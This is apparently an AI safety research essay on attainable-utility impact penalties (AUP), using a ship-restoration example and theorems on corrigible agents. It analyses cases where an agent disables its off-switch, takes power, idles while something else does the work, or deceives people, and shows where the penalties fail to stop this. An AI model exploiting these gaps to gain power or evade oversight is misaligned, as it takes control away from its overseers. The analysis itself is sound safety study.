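The next change is to the scale term, because dividing by $Q_R(s,\varnothing)$ makes the penalty smaller as the agent becomes more powerful, when it should become larger. Turner also suspects that going from 90 to 99 per cent of the attainable maximum involves taking far more from other people than going from 50 to 90 per cent. The new divisor is the disadvantage of inaction, $V_R^*(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)$, which is how much the agent loses by idling for one step. When an opportunity will still be available on the next step, both $\Delta$ and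 this divisor are small, so their ratio doesn't vanish. If the divisor is zero, idling is optimal and the agent idles.

Finally, Turner penalizes only increases. The absolute value was there to protect other goals, and they have left the formula. An agent that uses up a one-off opportunity becomes less able to earn $R$, and Turner sees no reason to discourage that. The result is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\Delta(s,a),\,0\big)}{V_R^*(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)}.$$

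Turner checked the formula on Correction, the gridworld with the off-switch. The revised agent disables the switch only when λ is at most 0.125, while one-step AUP with random goals disables it at values up to 1.

That is less reassuring than it looks. When the primary reward depends only on the state, the immediate rewards cancel in the divisor, leaving γ times the $\Delta$ of the best action. Every step along the best route then incurs a penalty of λ/γ, or roughly λ, whatever the step does. A route of eight steps to a reward of 1 stops being worthwhile at about λ = 1/8, which would account for the 0.125, but the same threshold would apply to an eight-step walk with no switch to disable.

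The harbour shows the opposite problem. In Turner's first version, the penalty for taking the fleet would be 249λ if the robot had a single chance, but only 0.004λ if the chance were still there on the next step. In the final formula, the penalty is about λ in both cases. This raises the second penalty but caps the first, so the robot takes the fleet unless λ is nearly 250. At a much lower λ, it already stops walking eight steps for a reward of 1.

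Two other researchers raised similar objections. Rohin Shah argued that the formula works more like an instruction to settle for a modest amount of reward than a limit on power. Krakovna expected an agent to either do nothing or maximise its reward, depending on λ.

This undermines Turner's method for choosing λ, which is to start high and lower it until the agent does something reasonably helpful. The method avoids catastrophe if, for example, the penalty for catastrophic plans is at least ten times the penalty for the most impactful plan the designers would accept. In the harbour, the takeover has the smaller penalty, about λ compared with 8λ for the walk. Lowering λ in fixed steps can also take the agent straight from doing nothing to being unsafe, as Lindner and colleagues point out. Even a correctly set limit might not last, because competing firms would keep allowing their systems a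 little more impact, as Turner expected on AXRP.

Armstrong's objection still applied after all four changes. Using $R$ as its own auxiliary goal does not answer it. An agent that limits its ability to earn $R$ is limiting the thing it wants, but something else can still bring about the states that $R$ rewards, and $\Delta$ is still zero for the no-op. Turner largely agreed, and wondered whether some design could remove the incentive. At the time, Turner would have been surprised if this problem were the one that made AUP fail, but later thought it somewhat more likely than not that it had no clean solution. By the 2021 interview on AXRP, Turner leaned towards thinking there was no clean way to stop an agent from wanting power while it still maximises a utility function, but saw "a chance" that some measure of ability at the main goal would work.

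### What the repair costs the hedge

The formula no longer contains M or F. In the ship example, if the robot waits, it can still replace the planks tomorrow, so its attainable utility for repairs is about 1. After either repair there is nothing left to replace, so that utility is 0. $\Delta$ is therefore negative whether the robot burns the old planks or stores them, and because neither action makes it better at repairs, neither is penalized. Burning scores 1 and storing 0.8 at every λ, so the robot burns the planks.

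| Action | Penalty with M and F as the auxiliary set | Turner's revised penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Replace and burn | 0.5λ | 0 |
| Replace and store | 0.05λ | 0 |
| Take over the harbour's fleet | 0 | about λ |
| Idle while something else does the work | 0 | 0 |

Krakovna raised the same difficulty with a higher-stakes example, a system rewarded for designing new viruses in a laboratory. The revised penalty discourages the system from reading biology textbooks, because that would make it better at its task. It doesn't discourage the system from accidentally letting a virus escape, because that wouldn't improve its ability to do the task. The original experiments used random goals, which could at least capture that kind of damage. Krakovna also complained that the revised version had been tested only in one small gridworld.

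Turner accepted that the revision was unsuitable for environments like SafeLife, where the danger is that the agent breaks things. It was meant for a system far more capable than people. Such a system would avoid breaking vases as long as people had power over it and could see the damage, so the main danger is that it takes that power away. On AXRP, Turner made a similar distinction between a robot that mustn't break things and a single dominant system that mustn't want control.

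Hedging between rival readings requires preventing breakage, because an agent usually loses the ability to satisfy a reading by destroying something that reading depends on, which may take hardly any power.

Limiting power and keeping readings attainable are therefore separate aims, and a single auxiliary set serves one better than the other. Designers could use two separately weighted penalties, one for changes in the attainable utility of the readings and one for gains in the robot's ability to earn its primary reward. The robot would then incur a penalty both for burning the timbers and for taking the fleet. The last row of the table would stay at zero, since both penalties measure only what this robot could do next, compared with doing nothing.

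## When the world-model changes under the penalty

The robot calculates the penalty inside its own world-model, whether designers penalize it for losing readings or for gaining power. Each auxiliary goal assigns a number to every state in that model. If the robot replaces the model, as de Blanc's agent did when it moved from classical to quantum physics, a goal written for the old states gives no numbers for the new ones, and its attainable utility is undefined. Changing the world-model is also one of the main ways a goal comes to have rival readings, so the hedge could fail when designers need it.

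### Impact during an ontological crisis

Turner thinks that people's sense of impact doesn't depend on any particular ontology. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, which Turner wrote as TurnTrout (2019), argues that an event matters to people when it changes how well they can get what they want. Jumbling stars that nobody will ever reach would be an enormous physical change with no impact on anyone.

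Turner supports this with two thought experiments. In the first, someone who has no idea what anything is made of gets a bonus of $20,000. The bonus presumably feels as important to them as it would to a physicist, so the feeling can't depend on the finer details of an ontology. In the second, someone reads a physics textbook and concludes that love can't exist, because there are only particles. If people judged impact by a fixed ontology, such a crisis shouldn't change their judgements. If they judge it by attainable utility, they should become very unsure what matters, because they can't say what they want to attain. Turner remembers having such a crisis and being unsure what was a big deal until it ended.

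One person's memory is weak evidence about how people in general judge impact. According to *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, the theory also requires an ontology that can represent what a person cares about. Any such ontology will work, but one that treats everything as a single state will not. This condition is the hard part for a hedge between readings, because AUP still works after a change of ontology if the new ontology can represent the readings, and the designers may not know whether it can.

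Turner told a commenter that the theory describes why people find things impactful and doesn't yet specify what to build. The difference matters here because a person in a crisis can feel uncertain and carry on, but the penalty formula needs a number for each reading. If a programmer substitutes a constant for a missing number, nothing the agent does can change its score under that reading, and the penalty weakens when people are least sure what they want.

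Kaj Sotala, another commenter, suggested that people resolve a crisis by asking what their old concepts were for. For example, American law used to hold that landowners controlled everything above their land, to an indefinite height. Aeroplanes made that rule unworkable, so Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Nobody had needed to decide how high ownership went until people could fly, and lawmakers then decided by considering what people wanted from land and from air travel.

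Turner liked the idea but asked how anyone can check whether a new ontology serves their values while those values are undefined. Sotala replied that most ontological crises don't affect the deepest values, which are feelings such as being loved or safe. That may be true of people, but an AUP agent has no deeper values beneath its reward functions unless someone writes them in.

Another commenter, jollybard, argued that there was no problem because concepts such as "cat" and "vase" "just get translated" when an ontology changes. This is plausible for cats and vases, which any sensible world-model can represent, but less helpful when a concept has several equally good translations, or none.

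### Readings about things that don't exist

In a later comment on the same essay, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth raised the case of a concept with no translation. Some people believe in ghosts and want them to be happy. In Wentworth's notation, such a person tries to maximise $\mathbb{E}[u(X)]$, the expected value of a utility function $u$ whose inputs $X$ are variables in the person's own world-model. Should an agent that protects what this person can attain preserve that expected value or $u(X)$ itself?

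Suppose the village that built the museum's ship believes that its drowned crew still live aboard, and one reading of "preserve the ship" is to keep the crew content. If the designers score how content the villagers think the crew are, the robot could burn the planks and still score well later by persuading the villagers that the crew approved. If they score how content the crew really are, the score is the same in every state of the world, because there is no crew. The robot's actions then can't change its attainable utility for this reading, so the reading adds nothing to the penalty.

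With the first version, AUP would not reward the robot for lying to the village, since this is only an auxiliary goal, but the penalty would discourage it from giving up its ability to lie. Teaching the villagers to check its reports would lower its attainable utility for that goal and so incur a penalty. A considerate agent, which gets a bonus for improving other people's prospects, would actually tell the lie if designers had defined the villagers' value function in terms of what the villagers believe.

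Turner agreed that this was a problem and added another example. If a driver keeps thinking, they will realise that the car is heading for a cliff and lower their estimate of what they can attain. An agent trying to preserve that estimate would distract the driver. Turner conceded that the definitions aren't good enough to serve directly as an objective. AUP is an attempt to get around this by penalising behaviour that would leave people unable to get what they want, without defining exactly what that is.

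The problem goes well beyond ghosts. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, points out that people mostly value things they infer and never observe directly, such as the happiness of strangers. They also want these things to be real, and wouldn't be satisfied with strangers who only looked happy. An AI that adopts a person's world-model may predict the world badly, but a better model may not contain the things the person values.

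Wentworth thinks some concepts do refer to something. Trees are a pattern that recurs in many places, and anyone who examines one tree learns something about the others, so even an alien with a very different world-model could pick out the pattern. The ship's original timbers partly pass this test, because their growth rings and tool marks are alike and a conservator who studies one plank knows what to expect from the next. But the test identifies a pattern in the wood, and someone who reads the museum's order as M, the reading on which the ship is its original timbers, may care about something else.

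Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, put the real and the believed versions of a goal into the same notation. Let $f_\omega(\xi)$ be how strongly some feature $\omega$ is present in a course of events $\xi$, let $g_\omega(o)$ be how strongly a person believes it is present after observing $o$, and let $r_\omega$ be how much the person values it. Then the true score and the score the person would give are

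$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega r_\omega f_\omega(\xi), \qquad G_O(o) = \sum_\omega r_\omega g_\omega(o).$$

For the contentment of ghosts, $f_\omega$ is zero in every course of events, but $g_\omega$ may not be. An agent trained on $g_\omega$ could learn to comfort the village, while one trained on $f_\omega$ would ignore the crew.

Lang and Forré want to recover the first score from the second. In an earlier experiment, people watching a video sometimes praised a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. If the trainers know that the viewers believed the hand was holding the ball, they can credit the praise to grasping. Lang and Forré prove that this kind of correction can recover the true score completely if the person's beliefs, across all observations, linearly cover every combination of features that can occur. They also show that a model with different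 features can replace the person's own model if a linear translation connects the two in a way that fits the person's beliefs. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of large general-purpose AI systems, but haven't tested this.

Their theory relies on $f_\omega(\xi)$ having a value for every feature and every course of events. It can correct a museum's mistake of taking a replica for an original timber, as long as there is a fact about which timbers are original.

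### How much error an auxiliary set can tolerate

If people's concepts are this hard to pin down, designers may have to solve that problem before they can use the penalty. A commenter on TurnTrout's essay, riceissa, argued that an agent can't calculate its impact on people without a detailed understanding of their values and ontology. Without it, the agent would either do nothing or make many mistakes. Designers would therefore need to make progress on teaching values first, and riceissa wasn't sure what attainable utility would add after that.

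Matthew Barnett replied that maximising a slightly wrong utility function might be catastrophic, but putting one in the auxiliary set probably wouldn't be, so the penalty needs less progress on values than a full solution does. He quoted Turner and colleagues' finding that AUP tends to preserve the ability to pursue the correct reward function even when the auxiliary set doesn't contain it. Turner agreed with Barnett.

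The reply holds up well for small errors. Suppose the designers write M carelessly, so it covers only eight of the ship's ten timbers. Burning all ten still reduces this version's attainable utility to zero, so the penalty discourages the fire almost as much as before. At worst, the robot burns the two timbers that M leaves out. If the careless version were the primary reward, the robot would have a reason to cut up those two timbers to patch the other eight, and perhaps to strip the museum's roof to shelter them. A wrong auxiliary goal can leave a harmful action unpenalized, but it doesn't reward the robot for it.

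The margin is smaller if the primary reward favours the action that the auxiliary set misses. If burning the two forgotten timbers saves a little labour, the robot will burn them at any penalty weight.

Barnett's reply is much weaker when a reading is missing altogether. The archaeologist's reading C, on which the robot should leave the site untouched, is nothing like M or F (the reading on which the ship is a working vessel). Without C, the robot did its repair and ruined the site. The finding that Barnett quoted does come from tests in which the correct goal was missing from the set. But Turner and colleagues drew their random goals over the same board states that the correct goal used, so the agent's ontology could still express that goal.

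Adding more auxiliary goals doesn't help if the ontology can't express the goal that matters. If the robot's model has one state for both an untouched site and a site with its silt churned up, churning the silt incurs no penalty, whatever goals are in the auxiliary set. The same is true of the colours that the SafeLife encoder never received. So riceissa seems right that designers need people's concepts, and Barnett seems right that they can manage with a rough version of people's values. A hedge against a change of ontology needs the concepts most, because the change puts them in doubt.

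Turner also said that the approach that looked most promising wouldn't require any value learning. The revised penalty of 2020 requires none, but it no longer protects M or F.

### When attainable utility stops tracking power

Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argued in 2022 that the penalty could still fail even with every reading's concepts in order, because attainable utility is a proxy. Designers measure it to limit an agent's power or its side effects. This works well in typical situations, where large changes in attainable utility usually accompany gains in power or damage to the surroundings. In more general situations, an agent can preserve attainable utility while it gains power or causes damage.

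Armstrong and Gorman describe this as model splintering, in which the concepts of power and side effects break down as the agent moves to a new world-model. They add that one could equally say the concepts stay the same but stop correlating with attainable utility. The agent that restricts its own future actions is an example of this within a single world-model.

A new world-model can break the connection without any such trick. In the robot's first model of the yard, burning a plank always meant losing it. Suppose the robot learns to record a plank's structure and rebuild it exactly from new wood. It can then burn the plank without reducing its attainable utility for any reading that requires only that structure. The formula can't determine whether the fire still counts as a side effect, because that depends on how people would extend the idea of damage to a world with such records.

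Armstrong and Gorman's proposed remedy is concept extrapolation, which Franklin and colleagues define as taking a concept, feature or goal defined in one context and extending it safely to a more general one. If someone could extend "power" and "side effect" in this way, designers could write a penalty that suits the new situation. This is somewhat circular, since the hedge was supposed to keep rival readings of a goal open until people had worked out how to extend it. The approach may still be worthwhile, because designers could reuse the same two concepts for every task, whereas each new goal has its own concepts to extend.

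### Uncertainty within a fixed set of states

An agent's uncertainty about the world is much easier to deal with when it knows all the possibilities. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, extends AUP to an agent that can't see the whole state. The agent has a belief $b$, a probability distribution over a set of states $\mathcal{S}$. After it acts and sees a person's reply, it has a new belief $b'$. With $k$ auxiliary utilities $u_i$, each between 0 and 1, the penalty is

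$$\text{BeliefAUP} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{S\sim b}\big[u_i(S)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S\sim b'}\big[u_i(S)\big]\Big|.$$

Nayebi's no-op leaves the world unchanged, so $b$ is also the agent's belief after doing nothing. Each $u_i$ scores states directly. For example, one might be 1 in states where the off-switch works and 0 elsewhere. To protect M, designers could set $u_i(S)$ to the attainable utility of M from state $S$, divided by 10.

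Suppose the yard holds two stacks of wood, and the robot thinks each is equally likely to be the ship's timbers. Burning one stack lowers the expected value for M from 1 to 0.5. With F unaffected, the penalty is 0.25, half of what it would be if the robot knew that stack was the ship's timbers, which seems reasonable. The formula handles other cases less well because it averages over states before taking the absolute value. If M stands at 0.5 and a solvent is equally likely to restore the timbers fully or dissolve them, the expected value stays at 0.5 and the penalty is zero. New information can also produce a penalty by itself. If the museum replies that the planks are replicas, the expected value for M falls even though nothing in the yard has changed.

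This penalty is the fourth of five objectives:

1. Deference gives +1 for waiting for a person's approval and −1 for acting without it or shutting down unprompted.
2. Switch access penalizes any change in the expected chance that the off-switch works.
3. Truthfulness gives +1 if all the agent's messages are true and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution is minus the belief-based penalty.
5. Task usefulness lies between $-B$ and $B$.

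The agent maximises a weighted sum in which the weights fall from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$, with gaps large enough that the task can't outweigh the other objectives. The weight on caution must satisfy $\alpha_4 > (2B/|c|)\,\alpha_5$, where $|c|$ is the smallest possible penalty above zero. If $|c|$ is 0.05, the penalty for storing the planks, and $B$ is 1, caution must have more than 40 times the weight of the task.

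Nayebi's first theorem covers a single round in which the agent and a person each see only part of the state. The best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and incurs no penalty, and pursues the task only within those limits. The proof assumes that some truthful message brings the penalty to zero. That assumption would fail for an approved repair that cracks a few timbers whatever the robot says.

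The second theorem allows for objectives that the agent has learned imperfectly and for imperfect planning, and the bound on the chance of failure grows in proportion to those errors. The third extends this to $T$ rounds and to agents that create successors:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \Big(\varepsilon_{\text{plan}} + \frac{4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}}{1-\gamma}\Big)\, C \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{-t}.$$

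Here the two $\varepsilon$ terms are the planning and learning errors, and $C$ depends on the gaps between the weights. The agent fails if it acts without approval, lies or becomes any less cautious. Nayebi also proves that, under certain conditions, the agent benefits people overall if the person in charge shuts it down whenever the task's expected usefulness is negative.

The third theorem requires each safety margin to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max} = \alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5$. Nayebi says that larger weights can achieve this for γ below 1/3 when $|c|$ is 1, and suggests clipping the rewards for higher γ. The limit must be lower than 1/3, because the margin for caution is less than $|c|\alpha_4$ and $B_{\max}$ is more than $4\alpha_4$ (the first three weights all exceed the fourth). The condition therefore fails unless γ is below $|c|/(8+|c|)$,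 which is 1/9 when $|c|$ is 1 and about 0.006 when it is 0.05. The gridworld agents used γ = 0.996. Clipping only the task reward wouldn't help, since the other four weights remain in $B_{\max}$. A small γ also makes the bound much looser. At γ = 0.1, the sum over ten rounds is about 1.1 billion, so the guarantee is useful only if the errors are almost zero.

The guarantee about successors holds by construction, because Nayebi defines the action that creates a successor so that it copies all five objectives. If an attacker overwrites those objectives, no program can decide in every case whether the altered agent will ever misbehave, but it is feasible to check whether it does so within a limited number of steps.

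All the uncertainty in this framework is about which state in $\mathcal{S}$ is real. The robot can be unsure which stack holds the ship's timbers because $\mathcal{S}$ includes both possibilities. If every state in $\mathcal{S}$ describes wood as a collection of lasting particles and physics turns out to work differently, no belief over $\mathcal{S}$ gives the truth any probability. The objectives for truthfulness and switch access have the same limit, because Nayebi defines both in terms of states. If a successor copied the objectives exactly but learned its own world-model, they would be functions of states it didn't use. Deference would survive best, since it depends only on the kind of move the agent makes. After a change of ontology the robot would still ask for approval, though it might describe its plan in terms the museum couldn't interpret.

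De Blanc drew the same distinction between not knowing which model is right and not knowing which state the world is in. One option in de Blanc's paper is to give the agent a probability distribution over many ontologies before it starts running. The programmer writes the utility function for one ontology, and a procedure translates it into the others. Designers could extend Nayebi's penalty in this way by letting $b$ range over ontology-state pairs, so that the agent's doubt about the ontology becomes ordinary doubt about the state. This covers only ontologies chosen in advance, though, and every reading must be translated into each one.

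### The ship after a change of physics

Suppose the ship robot learned a physics in which each particle keeps its identity over time, and now adopts one in which particles of the same kind have no individual identities. "The original timbers" used to mean a particular collection of matter. In the new model, there is no fact about whether two states contain the same particles, so M no longer has a clear referent. The robot has also learned to scan a plank and rebuild it later in every detail.

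M has at least two possible successors. Under a history reading, an original timber is wood with an unbroken history going back to the builders' yard. Under a structure reading, it is any wood with the same structure, including a perfect rebuild. The two readings picked out the same wood as long as nobody could rebuild a plank. If the robot scans the planks and then burns them, it preserves everything that matters under the structure reading and nothing that matters under the history reading.

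| Option | Primary reward | $Q$, history | $Q$, structure | $Q_F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Replace and burn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Scan, replace and burn | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Replace and store | 0.8 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

The designers can drop M, map it to the nearest new concept, or keep both successors as separate readings that share M's old weight. At λ = 1, the scores are:

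| Option | Drop M | Map M to structure | Keep both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace and burn | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scan, replace and burn | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Replace and store | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Dropping M removes all protection for the timbers, and the robot burns them without a scan. This would be acceptable if, as with the ghosts, the new model had nothing in M's place that anyone could care about. But a missing referent shows only that the old definition has failed. The rule could also give the robot an incentive to study first and burn the planks afterward. If it can foresee that learning the new physics will remove M from its auxiliary set, burning them one step later scores about 0.996 after discounting, while storing them straight away scores 0.75.

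De Blanc's approach is to map M to the nearest concept, and the result depends on how "nearest" is defined. De Blanc defines it by how well each model predicts the other. Two planks with identical structures behave identically from now on, so they would probably count as the same under this criterion, and M would map to the structure reading. The robot would then scan the planks and burn them without penalty. If the designers chose the history reading, the robot would store the planks.

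The corridor example shows how a translation can blur a goal. If the agent's goal had been to stand at the third of the four old locations, de Blanc's map would have given the new fourth location a utility of 1 and the new middle location about 0.5. The map also loses information about the middle location, since translating that location into the old model and back recovers it only 28 per cent of the time. The search found several locally best maps, and de Blanc reported the best from ten runs. The rejected maps might be worth keeping for a hedge, because each gives another candidate reading of the goal.

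Sotala's question about what a concept was for could help the museum choose. The museum needs the history reading if it wants visitors to touch what the builders touched, but the structure reading is enough if it wants to study old joinery. Comparing predictions can't settle the choice, because the museum would expect every plank to behave the same way under either purpose. Sotala also warned that people often come to value something for its own sake after first wanting it for another purpose. The museum might find that it wants the old wood even when it can't name a purpose that requires it.

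Keeping both successors lets the robot store the planks while the museum considers the question. How many successors to keep depends on the size of the change. Armstrong told Filan that a car in a new colour has a "trivial single extrapolation", whereas after an extreme change of ontology it may be unclear what to do. Each extra successor weakens the others, much as copies of F weakened M. Suppose M has $k$ successors with equal shares of its weight, and only the history reading requires the old planks. Scanning and burning them then has a penalty of $0.5/k$, and storing them has a penalty of 0.05. At λ = 1, the robot stores the planks with three successors but scans and burns them with four, when burning scores 0.775 and storing scores 0.75. If every successor has M's full weight instead, the robot switches to burning at five successors.

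The delayed specification game works better with a long list, provided that the museum will soon say what it meant. If M's successors have a total credence of 0.5 and F has the rest, the expected total is 10.3 for storing the planks and $10.9 - 10p$ for scanning and burning them, where $p$ is the credence in the history reading. The robot therefore stores the planks if $p$ is above 0.06, which allows up to eight equally likely successors. But if nobody thinks of the history reading, scanning and burning beats storing under both rules, and AUP doesn't penalize it at any λ.
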